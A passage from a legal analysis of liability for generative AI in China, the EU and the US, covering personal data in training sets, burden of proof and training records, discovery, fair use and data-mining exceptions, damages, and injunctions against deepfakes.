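Many websites have a file that tells automated programs which pages not to copy. If the firm's site has one, it is less clear whether this counts as a refusal under Article 6, which refers to refusal by the individual, because the firm wrote the file, not the architect. But the file still affects what uses she could have expected, and a developer that ignores it will find it harder to argue that its processing is reasonable.

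### A patient's forum post

A teacher with a rare disease writes about her symptoms on a patients' forum. She uses a nickname, but mentions her city, job and year of birth. Anyone can read the forum without logging in.

The nickname may not hide her identity. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, a city of five million has about 500 patients. If half are women and one in 50 of those women is a teacher, about five people fit the description, and she is probably the only one born in her year. The post is therefore personal information, and it is sensitive because it discloses her illness.

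The teacher published the post herself, so the developer can argue that Article 6 applies. But *论相对公开个人信息的合理使用*, a paper on the reasonable use of public personal information, argues that much of what people publish is only "relatively public". It proposes judging whether a use is reasonable by the person's expectations of privacy. The teacher expected other patients to read her post and perhaps reply, but she had little reason to expect that a chatbot might repeat it to a parent at her school.

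The developer has a much weaker case for using the post than for using the architect's profile. Training a medical model may require examples of how patients describe symptoms, but not this patient's city, job and year of birth. The developer could remove those details or replace them with broader ones, such as "a woman in her thirties". It should also delete duplicates of the post to make memorisation less likely. If it cannot make the post safe, it should leave it out or ask for consent.

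If her brother had written the post, she would not have published the information herself, so the developer would have to show that he had lawfully made it public. That is doubtful if she had told him about the disease in confidence.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data, even if it is public. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interests". To do so, they must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

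In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied this test to Meta, which planned to train AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court refused a consumer organisation's request for an urgent order to stop the training. It accepted that Meta wanted an assistant adapted to regional customs, and it saw no sufficiently reliable alternative to using the posts.

Several safeguards helped Meta. It used only public posts, removed some identifying details and let users object or make their posts private. The court thought people who posted after 26 June 2024 should have expected AI training, because Meta had announced its plans earlier that month. People who posted before then could not have expected it, but they had about six weeks to object before training began.

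The reasoning is less convincing for people who appear in somebody else's post. A former pupil pictured on a school's page could not object, and neither could the school, because Meta gave institutional accounts no way to do so. The court acknowledged this but considered the risk low, since a detail that appears only once in a huge dataset is unlikely to reappear in an answer.

Sensitive data was a bigger obstacle because the GDPR generally prohibits processing information about health, religion or sexual orientation, and the court was certain that Meta's data would contain some. An exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves, but not what others post about them. For information posted by others, the court held that the prohibition would apply only once the person described asked Meta to remove the data. It borrowed this idea from a 2019 EU Court of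 Justice ruling on search engines.

The comparison with search engines is weak. A search engine can remove a link after a complaint, but the Cologne court itself accepted that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent. The court also relied on the EU's ambition to lead in trustworthy AI, which is a policy goal, not an exception to the GDPR. heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that the judgment is final but that the parties can still bring full proceedings, so another court may take a different view.

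Article 6 and the Cologne ruling both rely heavily on the right to refuse. This right works best when the developer runs the platform, as Meta does, because Meta could email its users and notify them in the app. A developer that copies a patients' forum does not have the users' email addresses. The Cologne court considered such copying a more serious intrusion than Meta's plan because Meta's safeguards would not apply to it.

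### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT after press reports of a technical fault on 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). It temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, then suspended the ban on conditions. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million. It found that OpenAI had:

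- not identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data
- given people inadequate information about how it used their data
- launched without a way to check users' ages
- failed to report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante
- not run a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered

On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision, considering only whether the Garante had the power to decide the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that processes data across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main establishment. Ireland's regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that the Garante should then have sent the case to Ireland.

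The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before OpenAI set up in Ireland. The court replied that a regulator's power should not depend on how the regulator classifies each breach. The court did not decide OpenAI's nine other objections, including its arguments about training and age checks. The ruling therefore does not show that OpenAI had a legal basis for training or that its safeguards were adequate.

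*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that it may leave nobody able to punish the early breaches, because Ireland had no connection with OpenAI when they happened. The worry is justified if Ireland cannot take over such cases, because a company facing a large fine could then escape it by opening an EU office shortly before the decision. But the court had a good reason to want a single regulator, since several countries could otherwise give a company conflicting orders over the same model.

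The Garante's 2023 ban had more effect than its later fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that, within weeks of the ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. Under Irish pressure, Meta paused its training plans for almost a year and added safeguards, and X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train Grok.

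The Garante has continued to fine AI companies. According to the Italian news agency Radiocor, it fined Character.AI's operator €158,000 in July 2026 for problems that included inadequate privacy information and weak protection for minors.

### False personal data

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to Poland's regulator about invented biographical details in ChatGPT's answers. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint in April 2024 after ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. It filed another in Norway in March 2025, after ChatGPT falsely told a man he had murdered two of his children.

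The complaint about the birthday shows what data protection adds to defamation law. A wrong date of birth rarely damages anyone's reputation, but it could cause trouble if a bank or an employer relied on it. A developer may be able to block the false date, but that does not give the person a correct answer.

China's Personal Information Protection Law also gives people a right to correction. In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) proposes presuming fault when a handler infringes someone's rights through false personal information, and applying ordinary fault liability to everyone else. People like the Nanjing lawyer would then no longer have to prove which precaution was missing.

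Zhu also considers cases in which nobody can tell whether the provider or a user caused the error. He suggests borrowing the Civil Code's rule on objects that fall from buildings, under which the possible culprits compensate the victim if nobody can identify the real one. The analogy is imperfect because a provider may have a record of the prompt and the answer, while the residents of a tower block usually have no record of who threw a bottle. A court should ask for the provider's records before it risks making an innocent user pay.

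### Privacy claims in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so people who sue AI developers have to combine state laws with older federal ones. The broadest claims have done badly. In *Cousart v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had taken personal data from across the internet to train its models. In May 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria, in California, dismissed their nearly 200-page complaint because it contained so much irrelevant material that he could hardly assess the legal claims, but he allowed them to file a better one. The ruling did not settle whether developers may train on public personal data.

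Claims about particular conversations have been more successful. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon alleged that Google's AI customer-service software had listened to their calls. California law restricts eavesdropping by third parties, but Google argued it was only a tool of the companies using its software. In February 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because Google allegedly had the ability to use the calls to improve its own AI models. On this reasoning, a system that prevents training on customers' calls protects a developer better than a promise not to train on them.

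*Young v. NeoCortext* is the closest American case to Liao's. Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued the company behind Reface, an app that puts users' faces on other people's bodies. In September 2023 a federal judge in California let him pursue a claim under the state's right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's name or likeness. Young had an advantage over Liao because he alleged that users could find him by name in the app and see his face before they replaced it.

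Illinois has stricter rules on facial information. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to obtain written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and allows damages of $1,000 or $5,000 without proof of loss. Clearview AI, which built a facial-recognition system from billions of photographs on the internet, faced claims under this law and others. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the claimants a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million by an earlier valuation. As in Liao's case, the company did not have consent to process the faces in the pictures just because the pictures were public.

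## Training records and the burden of proof

An illustrator who suspects that a company trained a model on her work can rarely prove it, because the company holds the training data, the records of how it trained the model and the logs of what users typed. The voice actor in Chengdu lost partly for this reason.

Each party to a Chinese civil case must normally prove the facts it relies on, which favours whoever holds the evidence. 程 calls this imbalance the biggest problem in AI disputes. The 2026 Opinions address it most directly in copyright cases, where Article 12 divides the burden of proof between the parties.

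### How Article 12 works

According to Li Jian of the Supreme People's Court, as reported by China Youth Daily, the copyright owner must first provide preliminary evidence that the defendant's AI generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work. An illustrator can do both by recording her screen as she types the prompt and placing the result beside her drawing.

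Li did not list access to the work among the facts the owner has to show. The Guangzhou court could presume access to Ultraman because he is famous, but few judges would presume that a developer had come across the work of an illustrator with 3,000 followers. Article 12 should therefore help little-known artists most, although Li's list was open-ended and a court could still ask for some sign of access.

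A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. It may also have to support its explanation with scientific theory. Li's reason was that the technology is complex and opaque and that nobody else can obtain this evidence.

Accounts differ on how much choice the judge has. Zhao writes that a developer "may be required" to produce the evidence, while 安 reports that courts should order it to. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences quoted by 安, considers this compulsory disclosure the most groundbreaking part of the rules on intellectual property. But disclosure is required only after the owner has found a similar output, so it does little for a novelist whose book was used in training but never resurfaced in an output.

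The duty also falls on developers. A service provider that bought access to someone else's model, like the operator in the Guangzhou case, has no training records to produce. The copyright owner could sue the developer as well, or ask the court to collect the evidence from the developer.

### Who is responsible for the copy

Even when copying is proved, a court must still decide who is responsible for it. According to People's Court Daily, under Article 12 courts should consider the type of AI service, the nature of the industry, the source of the training data, how far each party took part, what necessary measures it took and what it earned.

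Most of these factors resemble those in the Hangzhou LoRA case. The most useful addition is the source of the training data. Li Zonghui, a law professor in Nanjing, told Shanghai Securities News that the source is an important yardstick for infringement. This factor supports the distinction between a platform that stores a user's LoRA and one whose own model can already draw the character.

Under a separate rule, users infringe if they use AI to generate something substantially similar to an earlier work that they knew or should have known of, unless they have a defence such as fair use. A user who typed "fox in the snow" and had never seen the illustrator's fox would not normally infringe.

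### Withheld evidence and technical experts

The Opinions discourage developers from keeping their records secret. As 程 explains, if a party refuses without good reason to produce documents or electronic data it holds, the court may accept the other side's argument that they would hurt that party's case. So if a developer refuses to search its index of training data for the illustrator's name, the judge can conclude that her drawings are in the data.

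The Supreme People's Court's general rules on civil evidence already allowed this inference. Repeating it for AI makes clear that judges should use it. 程 gives the example of a car maker that holds the raw data about a crash. The inference also applies outside copyright, so it might have helped the Chengdu voice actor more than Article 12 would have.

Secrecy alone should seldom count as a good reason for a developer to withhold training records, because Chinese courts can examine trade secrets in private. But if a request covers every file the developer has ever collected, a judge could reasonably narrow it to the disputed works.

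Judges also need help to understand what they receive. Under Article 17, they must explain to the parties what they need to prove and guide them in producing it, a duty that the adjudication committee had the drafters add, according to People's Court Daily. The article also tells courts to make full use of four kinds of helper on technical questions:

- people's assessors, who are members of the public sitting alongside judges and may have technical training
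- appraisers, who give a formal opinion on a specialist question
- expert assistants, whom a party brings to court to explain or challenge technical evidence
- technical investigation officers, who advise the judges but have no vote

An expert can sometimes test whether a model was trained on a particular picture without seeing the training records. Many image models learn by restoring pictures to which the developer has added random noise. The expert could add noise to the illustrator's fox and measure how well the model restores it, then do the same with 20 similar drawings she made after the developer had finished training. If the model restores the fox far better than the others, it probably learned from the fox. The test can mislead if the fox is an easier picture to restore, so it works best alongside other evidence.

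### A near-copy and no records

Suppose the illustrator's fox carries a cracked lantern past a shop with a misspelt sign. She types "fox with a lantern in the snow" into an image app 50 times, and 18 of the pictures have the same pose, crack and spelling mistake. She sues the developer, which says its model produced them independently.

The court orders the developer to produce its training records. The developer replies that it bought a set of pictures in 2023 from a contractor that has since closed, and that it deleted the pictures after training and kept no list of them.

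The rule on withheld evidence does not quite apply, because the developer has nothing to withhold. The developer would probably still lose on whether the model copied her drawing, because she has met her initial burden of proof and a party that cannot prove the facts behind its defence normally bears the consequences. The spelling mistake also makes coincidence very unlikely.

Damages depend on fault. The Interim Measures require providers to use lawful training data and to explain its source, scale and type to regulators who ask. A developer that cannot give this explanation will struggle to show that it chose its data carefully. But missing records are weak evidence of whether it had a reasonable filter on its output, and the judge should consider that separately.

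If the pictures shared only a snowy scene and a watercolour style, the illustrator's claim would fail at the first step, and the developer's record-keeping would not matter. If a user had uploaded the illustrator's drawing and asked for a copy, the developer could show this with its prompt logs and would not need training records.

A harder case is a developer that deletes its data because it expects to be sued. Chinese evidence rules let a judge accept the other side's account of a document if the party holding it destroyed it to prevent its use. That motive is hard to prove if the company routinely deletes everything after training. Courts can reduce the temptation to delete data by ensuring that a developer with no records is never better off than one with bad records.

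### Why the court left training undecided

Article 12 concerns what a model generates. The Supreme People's Court did not decide whether a developer infringes copyright merely by training on works without permission. According to its commentary, as reported by 安, those it consulted disagreed on this question.

One side would treat training as fair use or as no infringement at all. They argue that training resembles human learning, does not interfere with the normal use of a work, and does not usually reproduce it. They also argue that developers need enormous numbers of works with scattered owners, so asking each owner for permission would be extremely expensive and would hold AI back.

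The other side answers that models sometimes reproduce works from their training data or generate content that competes with those works. It also thinks a single rule would be too crude, because training varies in nature and is only sometimes commercial. It argues, too, that China's existing fair use provisions do not cover training.

The last argument is the strongest legally. China's Copyright Law lists the permitted uses, such as private study, news reporting and teaching, and lets other laws and administrative regulations add to the list. A judge who wanted to permit commercial training would have to interpret one of the listed uses very broadly or find that training does not involve copying in the relevant sense, as the Shanghai appeal court came close to doing in the Medusa case.

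The argument about cost is better as a reason to change the law. It is persuasive for a billion web pages by unknown authors, but much less persuasive for a film studio's catalogue, because one contract could cover thousands of hours of video. The comparison with human learning is weaker, because a person can read a novel without copying it, but a developer normally copies the file before training begins.

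People's Court Daily reports that the drafters plan to guide lower courts through reference cases and answers on the courts' internal advice platform until the position is clearer. This is a sensible way to gain experience, but the first judges to face the question will have to decide it without a national rule, and a developer could get different rulings in Beijing and Shanghai.

### The cases against Xiaohongshu and MiniMax

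Two Chinese cases raise the question directly. In 2023 four illustrators sued the operator of Xiaohongshu, a social media platform, and a related company in the Beijing Internet Court. They alleged that the companies had trained Trik, an AI drawing tool, on the illustrators' pictures without permission. The court heard the case in June 2024.

In the other case, which Chinese media reported in January 2025, the video-streaming company iQiyi sued MiniMax in Shanghai. It alleged that MiniMax had used its copyrighted material in training and generating content, and sought about 100,000 yuan. Neither court had published a judgment by the end of 2025.

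Article 12 should help claimants like the illustrators, who had to infer what was in the training data from similarities in the output. iQiyi can more easily point to famous characters. In either case, a court could rule only on copied outputs and avoid deciding whether training itself infringes. It would have to decide that if the developer's records showed that the works were used in training but the outputs were not similar enough to infringe.

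### Discovery in the OpenAI cases

American claimants can obtain a company's records much earlier. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence, they can request internal documents, question employees under oath and inspect data. They need a plausible complaint to reach this stage, but not proof of a similar output.

In the newspapers' case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' lawyers spent more than 150 hours in late 2024 searching training data on computers that OpenAI had set up for them. They then complained that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased part of their work.

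The newspapers also wanted to know how often ordinary users received copied articles. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant and that producing them threatened users' privacy. The privacy concern is serious, since people can identify themselves in what they type. But a large sample is better evidence of what ordinary users received than prompts the newspapers wrote themselves.

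OpenAI deleted two collections of pirated books in 2022, before the authors sued. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered it to disclose internal messages about the deletion, and OpenAI said it would appeal. Under US federal rules, a company must preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. If it loses them through carelessness, the judge can order steps to remedy the harm to the other side. The judge can tell a jury to assume the lost records were unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

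Discovery would give the illustrator far more information than Article 12 would, but few individuals can pay lawyers and engineers to search a training set for 150 hours. Article 12 leaves most of that work to the developer. This suits a small claim better, but it relies on the developer to search honestly.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive requires less of claimants than American litigation does, though it covers injuries and not copyright. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider how to protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A Chinese judge may draw the equivalent conclusion but doesn't have to.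 Under the directive, the parents of the child who received the wrong dose of paracetamol could ask for the chatbot's safety tests, and if the company refused a court order to disclose them, it would have to prove that the chatbot was not defective.

Copyright owners rely on an older directive, from 2004, that lets a court order the other side to produce specified evidence once the owner has presented what is reasonably available. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, large developers list only the biggest 10% of the websites they copied from, so an illustrator's small site may not be listed even if it was copied. In December 2025 French senators proposed going further by having courts presume that a developer used a work if there are signs that make this likely. Their proposal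 resembles Article 12 but would cover training as well as output.

### Fair use and text and data mining

US courts decide whether training is fair use, a flexible defence that depends mainly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Two days later Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not proved that its model harmed their market, but he warned that other claimants might succeed. In February 2025 another federal judge had rejected fair use for Ross Intelligence, which used Westlaw's legal summaries to build a competing search tool that was not generative. An appeals court heard Ross's appeal that December. These trial-court rulings do not bind other judges, but Alsup's makes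 it especially important for developers to record where they got each copy.

EU law permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, under a 2019 directive. Research organisations may mine works they can lawfully access. Commercial developers may do so too, unless the owner has reserved the right, normally in machine-readable form if the work is online. In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that had used his picture to build an AI training dataset. It held that the written objection on the website was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The Munich court in *GEMA v. OpenAI* held that the exception for text and data mining does not cover lyrics memorised in a model. The Court of Justice has not yet decided how far the exception covers generative AI.

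### What a careful developer would keep

Zhao expects records of training data to matter in litigation as well as in regulatory compliance. A developer that sells a model in all three markets should be able to produce:

- the source and date of each file, with any licence or purchase contract
- the website's terms and machine-readable restrictions on the day of copying
- what it removed, including duplicates and works whose owners had objected
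- which version of the data it used for which model, and the main training settings
- tests of how often the model reproduces protected works, and what the developer did about the results

Much of this costs little if the developer starts before training. A one-kilobyte entry for each of two billion pictures would take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The pictures themselves, at 200 kilobytes each, would take up 400 terabytes. The developer could also store a short fingerprint of each picture, using a method that gives near-identical pictures near-identical fingerprints. At eight bytes each, the fingerprints would take up 16 gigabytes. The developer could use them to check for the illustrator's fox years later, though the search might miss a heavily cropped copy.

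Reconstructing the history of an old dataset is much more expensive. Staff may have left, websites may have closed, and a supplier's contract may cover millions of files without listing them. A small company that adapts an open model often cannot obtain the original records. A court should expect such a company to document its own additions and keep whatever the original developer published.

Keeping the full training data carries legal risks too. Alsup ruled that an archive of pirated books can infringe copyright even if training on books does not, and keeping files about people creates separate privacy duties. Keeping only a list of the files and their fingerprints avoids most of these problems, but it proves less than the files would if the parties dispute what a picture showed.

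Developers are also reluctant to disclose their data because competitors could learn which sources they chose and in what proportions. Private hearings and inspection on the developer's computers reduce this risk, but the other side's experts still see the material, and some may later work for a rival.

The most uncomfortable drawback of keeping good records is that they may prove the owner's case. A developer whose index contains the fox can no longer claim that its model invented it. But the developer can still use its records to show that it had a licence, removed duplicates or tested for copying, which it could not do without them.

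## Damages, injunctions and the limits of published cases

A company has more reason to take precautions if leaving them out is expensive. In China, the damages for leaving them out have mostly been low.

### What claimants asked for and what they got

| Case | Claimed (yuan) | Awarded (yuan) | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraman pictures, Guangzhou | 300,000 | 10,000 | Order to block Ultraman pictures |
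| Ultraman LoRA, Hangzhou | 300,000 | 30,000 | Deletion of the infringing pictures and LoRAs |
| Yin's cloned voice, Beijing | 600,000 | 250,000 | Apology |
| Li's invented conviction, Nanjing | More than 450,000 | 0 | Written apology |
| Liang's invented campus, Hangzhou | 9,999 | 0 | None |

Courts also awarded 100,000 yuan against the companies behind the tool for generating fake recommendation posts, 50,000 against the user who made the Medusa LoRAs, and 3,500 over the two claims about face-swap templates. The two Ultraman awards include the licensee's costs, so the licensee may have lost money on both cases after paying its lawyers.

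Yin received the most in damages, probably because voice actors sell their voices. The Beijing Internet Court based the sum partly on the market value of similar products and how often people had played the cloned voice. A picture of Ultraman generated on request had no comparable price.

### What the precautions might cost

Suppose a small site generates a million pictures a year. Every figure here is an assumption, not a market price:

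- An engineer spends 20 days, at 1,500 yuan a day, building a prompt filter and a check on finished pictures (30,000 yuan).
- Each check costs 0.01 yuan to run (10,000 yuan a year).
- An employee who costs 120,000 yuan a year spends half their time on complaints (60,000 yuan a year).

The filter would cost 100,000 yuan in its first year, ten times the Guangzhou award. If the site has a 20% chance each year of losing one such case, and its own lawyers charge 60,000 yuan, it would lose an average of 14,000 yuan a year with the Guangzhou award, or 18,000 with the Hangzhou award. A company that considered only these costs would not build the filter unless copyright owners sued it often.

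It would probably still meet the three duties in the Guangzhou ruling, since doing so would cost 4,500 yuan for three days' work at the same rate, plus some time to read the complaints. Awards of this size can therefore encourage the cheapest precautions, but not the filter that would do most to stop the copying.

Filtering can also expose a company to liability. In another case in the Beijing court's collection, a platform's detection tool classified a user's short post, which included advice on learning to drive, as unlabelled AI text. The platform hid the post and barred the user from posting for a day. The court held that the platform had broken its contract because it could not adequately explain the tool's result. A company that filters should therefore budget for handling users' appeals.

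### Why awards are small

Xu Wei expects low awards to be normal for generative AI. In a copyright case, the court can start from the owner's loss or the infringer's profit, but both are hard to calculate. A generated picture does not obviously replace the sale of a DVD. A provider's logs may show how often its model generated Ultraman, but not how much each picture added to the provider's profits. If a site made 2 million yuan and one picture in 2,000 showed Ultraman, a proportional share would be only 1,000 yuan.

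Courts therefore usually award statutory damages, which China's Copyright Law sets at between 500 yuan and 5 million yuan. Judges choose a sum within that range based on factors such as how serious the fault was and how far the infringement spread. Xu Wei thinks both factors favour providers. A provider may foresee that its model will infringe somebody's rights, but not whose, so it is normally only negligent. The infringement also spreads less because each answer goes to one user. On this view, the Guangzhou award may have been slightly punitive if the site had generated few pictures of Ultraman.

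People whose personality rights are infringed have a similar problem. Most never planned to sell the use of their face or name, so they cannot show that they lost a fee, and they can be compensated for emotional harm only if it is serious. If a user republishes a false answer, Xu Wei would hold the user, not the provider, liable for the additional damage.

The argument about negligence is convincing until someone complains, but Xu Wei accepts that a provider that does nothing after a complaint may be acting intentionally. The argument about limited spread fits a private chat, but not the answer about Li on a public search page or a LoRA that anyone could download from a homepage. Xu Wei also counts the state's encouragement of the AI industry in providers' favour. That encouragement might justify a subsidy, but it does not reduce the victim's loss.

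### Many small claims, or a regulator

Xu Wei doubts that small awards add up, because generative AI causes what he calls "mass micro-torts", in which many people each lose a little and few of them sue. He thinks damages alone cannot deter these torts, so regulators must also impose penalties.

Xu Wei supports fixed statutory damages for infringements of personality rights. Legislators drafting the Personal Information Protection Law considered setting damages at 500 to 1,000 yuan per victim, but rejected the proposal because one leak can affect huge numbers of people. Xu Wei thinks generative AI is less likely to produce such large total damages, since a user has to prompt each output.

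If an app used 20,000 people's videos without consent and 2% of them each won 1,000 yuan, it would pay 400,000 yuan, enough to matter to a small company. But few people would go to court for 1,000 yuan, so the deterrent would depend on someone suing on behalf of the group. The Personal Information Protection Law lets prosecutors and certain consumer organisations do this.

According to People's Daily, the 2026 Opinions support punitive damages for buyers when a seller's use of AI to imitate a celebrity amounts to fraud. Under China's consumer law these are normally three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. The seller pays them, so they do little to deter the company that supplied the cloning tool.

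Regulators probably deter more than private claimants do, since suspension can cost a company far more than 10,000 yuan. Merits & Tree reports that by July 2026 the first stage of a Cyberspace Administration campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, but these totals do not show how many of the products had harmed a particular person. Criminal law is harsher still, and Merits & Tree also lists a January 2026 appeal hearing in what it describes as the first Chinese case of an AI service provider receiving a criminal sentence over pornographic content.

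### Urgent injunctions under Article 8

Damages come too late for some victims. Article 997 of the Civil Code already provided for an urgent court order, and Article 8 of the 2026 Opinions sets out how courts should use it. As MLex's *China's top court to step up injunction enforcement to protect personality rights* (2025) explains, a person can ask a court to stop an infringement of their personality rights if it is happening or imminent and could cause irreparable damage.

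Si Yanli, deputy head of the Supreme People's Court's research office, gave the example of someone using another person's face in AI-generated sexual smears. China Youth Daily quotes her as saying that a court can order the user to stop, and can also order the online platform and the AI provider to take necessary measures.

Suppose a student finds classmates sharing a video that puts her face on a naked body. She gives the court the video, the original selfie and screenshots of the group chat. The court could order the classmate who made the video to stop, the chat platform to remove it and the AI service to reject further uploads of the selfie. The service could do this by comparing new uploads with a stored digital fingerprint of the selfie.

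Another selfie would get past that check. Comparing faces would work better, but the service would have to process the student's facial information, which generally requires her consent. The best precaution would be to refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph.

Shen Weixing told CCTV News that courts should fit measures to the situation and go no further than necessary, which leaves platforms some room to develop. Closing a whole video app over one clip would probably go too far, but disabling a function that digitally undresses people would not, particularly since pornography is illegal in China.

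To get an injunction, the student does not have to prove that the AI service was careless or show how much she has lost. If the service disobeys the order, the Civil Procedure Law allows a fine of up to 1 million yuan, four times Yin's award. An injunction may therefore influence a provider more than the prospect of damages. But the student has to discover the video before she can seek one, and an injunction cannot remove copies people have already saved.

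The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms that host users' content to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request, even without a court order. The law is less useful against a tool that makes such images without hosting them. In January 2026, according to Merits & Tree, Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised deepfakes of her, and the EU began investigating X over sexually explicit images made by Grok.

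### Why courts block outputs but rarely alter models

The Guangzhou court would not order the operator to delete training data it did not have. The Hangzhou court ordered the platform to delete only the infringing Ultraman LoRAs, which are small model files. They served mainly to draw one character, so deleting them had little effect on other users.

A general model has no such separate file to delete. If retraining cost 30 million yuan, ordering it would cost the company 1,000 times the Hangzhou award, and every user might lose access in the meantime. A filter can remove most of the harm for far less. A judge can also supervise a filter more easily, since anyone can type in prompts and look at the results, whereas only an expert can examine what a model has learned.

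Article 7 of the 2026 Opinions reflects this preference, since it does not mention retraining among the necessary measures, though a court could still require it. Xu Wei adds that necessary measures need not guarantee that the content will never reappear. The measures a court can expect depend on the business and the available technology, and copyright filters are more mature than filters for other rights.

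The main objection to a filter is that it gives no protection once the company publishes the model. To address this, a court could let the company keep using the model behind a filter but forbid it to release the model until it has removed the infringing material.

US and European authorities have been more willing to interfere with models. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built from users' photographs without proper consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a regulator may order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. The Munich court's order in *GEMA v. OpenAI* covers lyrics inside the models as well as in their answers.

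### Larger sums in the United States and Europe

The largest payment came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which Judge Alsup distinguished training on books from keeping a pirated library. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, to settle claims over the pirated copies. The settlement did not concern anything its chatbot had written. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy its models.

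At about 20,000 yuan per book, the payment falls between the two Ultraman awards. The comparison is rough because it sets books against a character and the infringements were different. But it suggests that the gap in totals is largely due to the number of works. A class action let a few authors sue on behalf of many, and US statutory damages for copyright normally run from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Across 480,000 books, even the $750 minimum comes to $360 million. The Ultraman licensee sued over one franchise and had to bring a separate case against each company.

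| Case | Remedy | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI settlement | Stake worth about $52 million | Compensating people whose faces the company had processed |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Agreement to keep guardrails | Preventing song lyrics in outputs |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Order to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation | Ending the copying of nine songs |
| Lehmann's cloned voice | €4,000 | Replacing the unpaid licence fee |
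| Italian regulator's decision on OpenAI | €15 million fine, later annulled | Punishing privacy breaches |

Only the Concord agreement and the GEMA order deal directly with what a language model may output. The agreement includes no payment for outputs, and the fines in the GEMA case would punish violations of the order and go to the state. The billion-dollar headline figure is therefore a poor guide to what a missing output filter costs in the United States or Europe.

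### What the published cases can support

The best-known duties of AI developers in China come from about a dozen rulings. Chinese courts took on 37.486 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, according to Zhang Jun's annual report. Most had nothing to do with AI, but even the roughly 700 face-theft cases attributed to one Guangzhou court far outnumber the AI rulings that lawyers regularly discuss.

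Courts also choose which cases to publicise. The claimant won at least something in all eight cases in the Beijing Internet Court's 2025 collection. This doesn't show how often claimants usually win, because a court that had rejected 70 of 100 claims could still find eight successful ones. A losing claimant, such as the Chengdu voice actor, is less likely to appear in a collection meant to teach people about their rights.

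Courts promote rulings for their own reasons. Zhang reports that a Hangzhou court gave the label "exemplary case" to its own judgment against a company that had dismissed a worker, saying AI could replace them. The Beijing court said its collection was meant to support the "healthy and orderly development" of the AI industry, according to China IP Law Update. The 2026 Opinions likewise tell judges to encourage exploration and tolerate failure.

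This policy could lead judges to favour companies, but the direction of any bias in the published cases is unclear. A court can serve the policy by clearing a careful company, as in Liang's case, or by showing the public that it will punish a careless one. The stated aim is a good reason to be sceptical of the Hangzhou court's warning about strict liability and innovation, but less reason to doubt a specific finding, such as that a site had no complaint form.

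Anonymity makes those findings harder to check, because an outsider who does not know which app a court examined cannot test its filter or find out how large the company was. The Beijing collection gives the kind of remedy in each case but not the sum, so nobody can calculate an average award from it. Summaries can also be wrong or incomplete. Official accounts differ on which companies infringed Yin's rights, and newspaper reports differ on when Li complained to Baidu.

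American and European evidence has gaps too. The parties settled *Garcia*, *Bartz* and Starbuck's claim against Meta, so no court finally decided whether those companies' precautions were adequate. But the full text of many US rulings is public and names the companies, so it is much easier to check a lawyer's summary.

Some conclusions hold even if the published Chinese cases are not typical. One judgment is enough to show that a company can be liable on particular facts, such as promoting copied characters on its homepage. Courts in Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Shanghai all considered complaint channels, so the importance of having one is also well supported. The duty to act after a complaint about personality rights has even stronger support, because it appears in the Civil Code and the 2026 Opinions and does not depend on which rulings the courts chose to publish.

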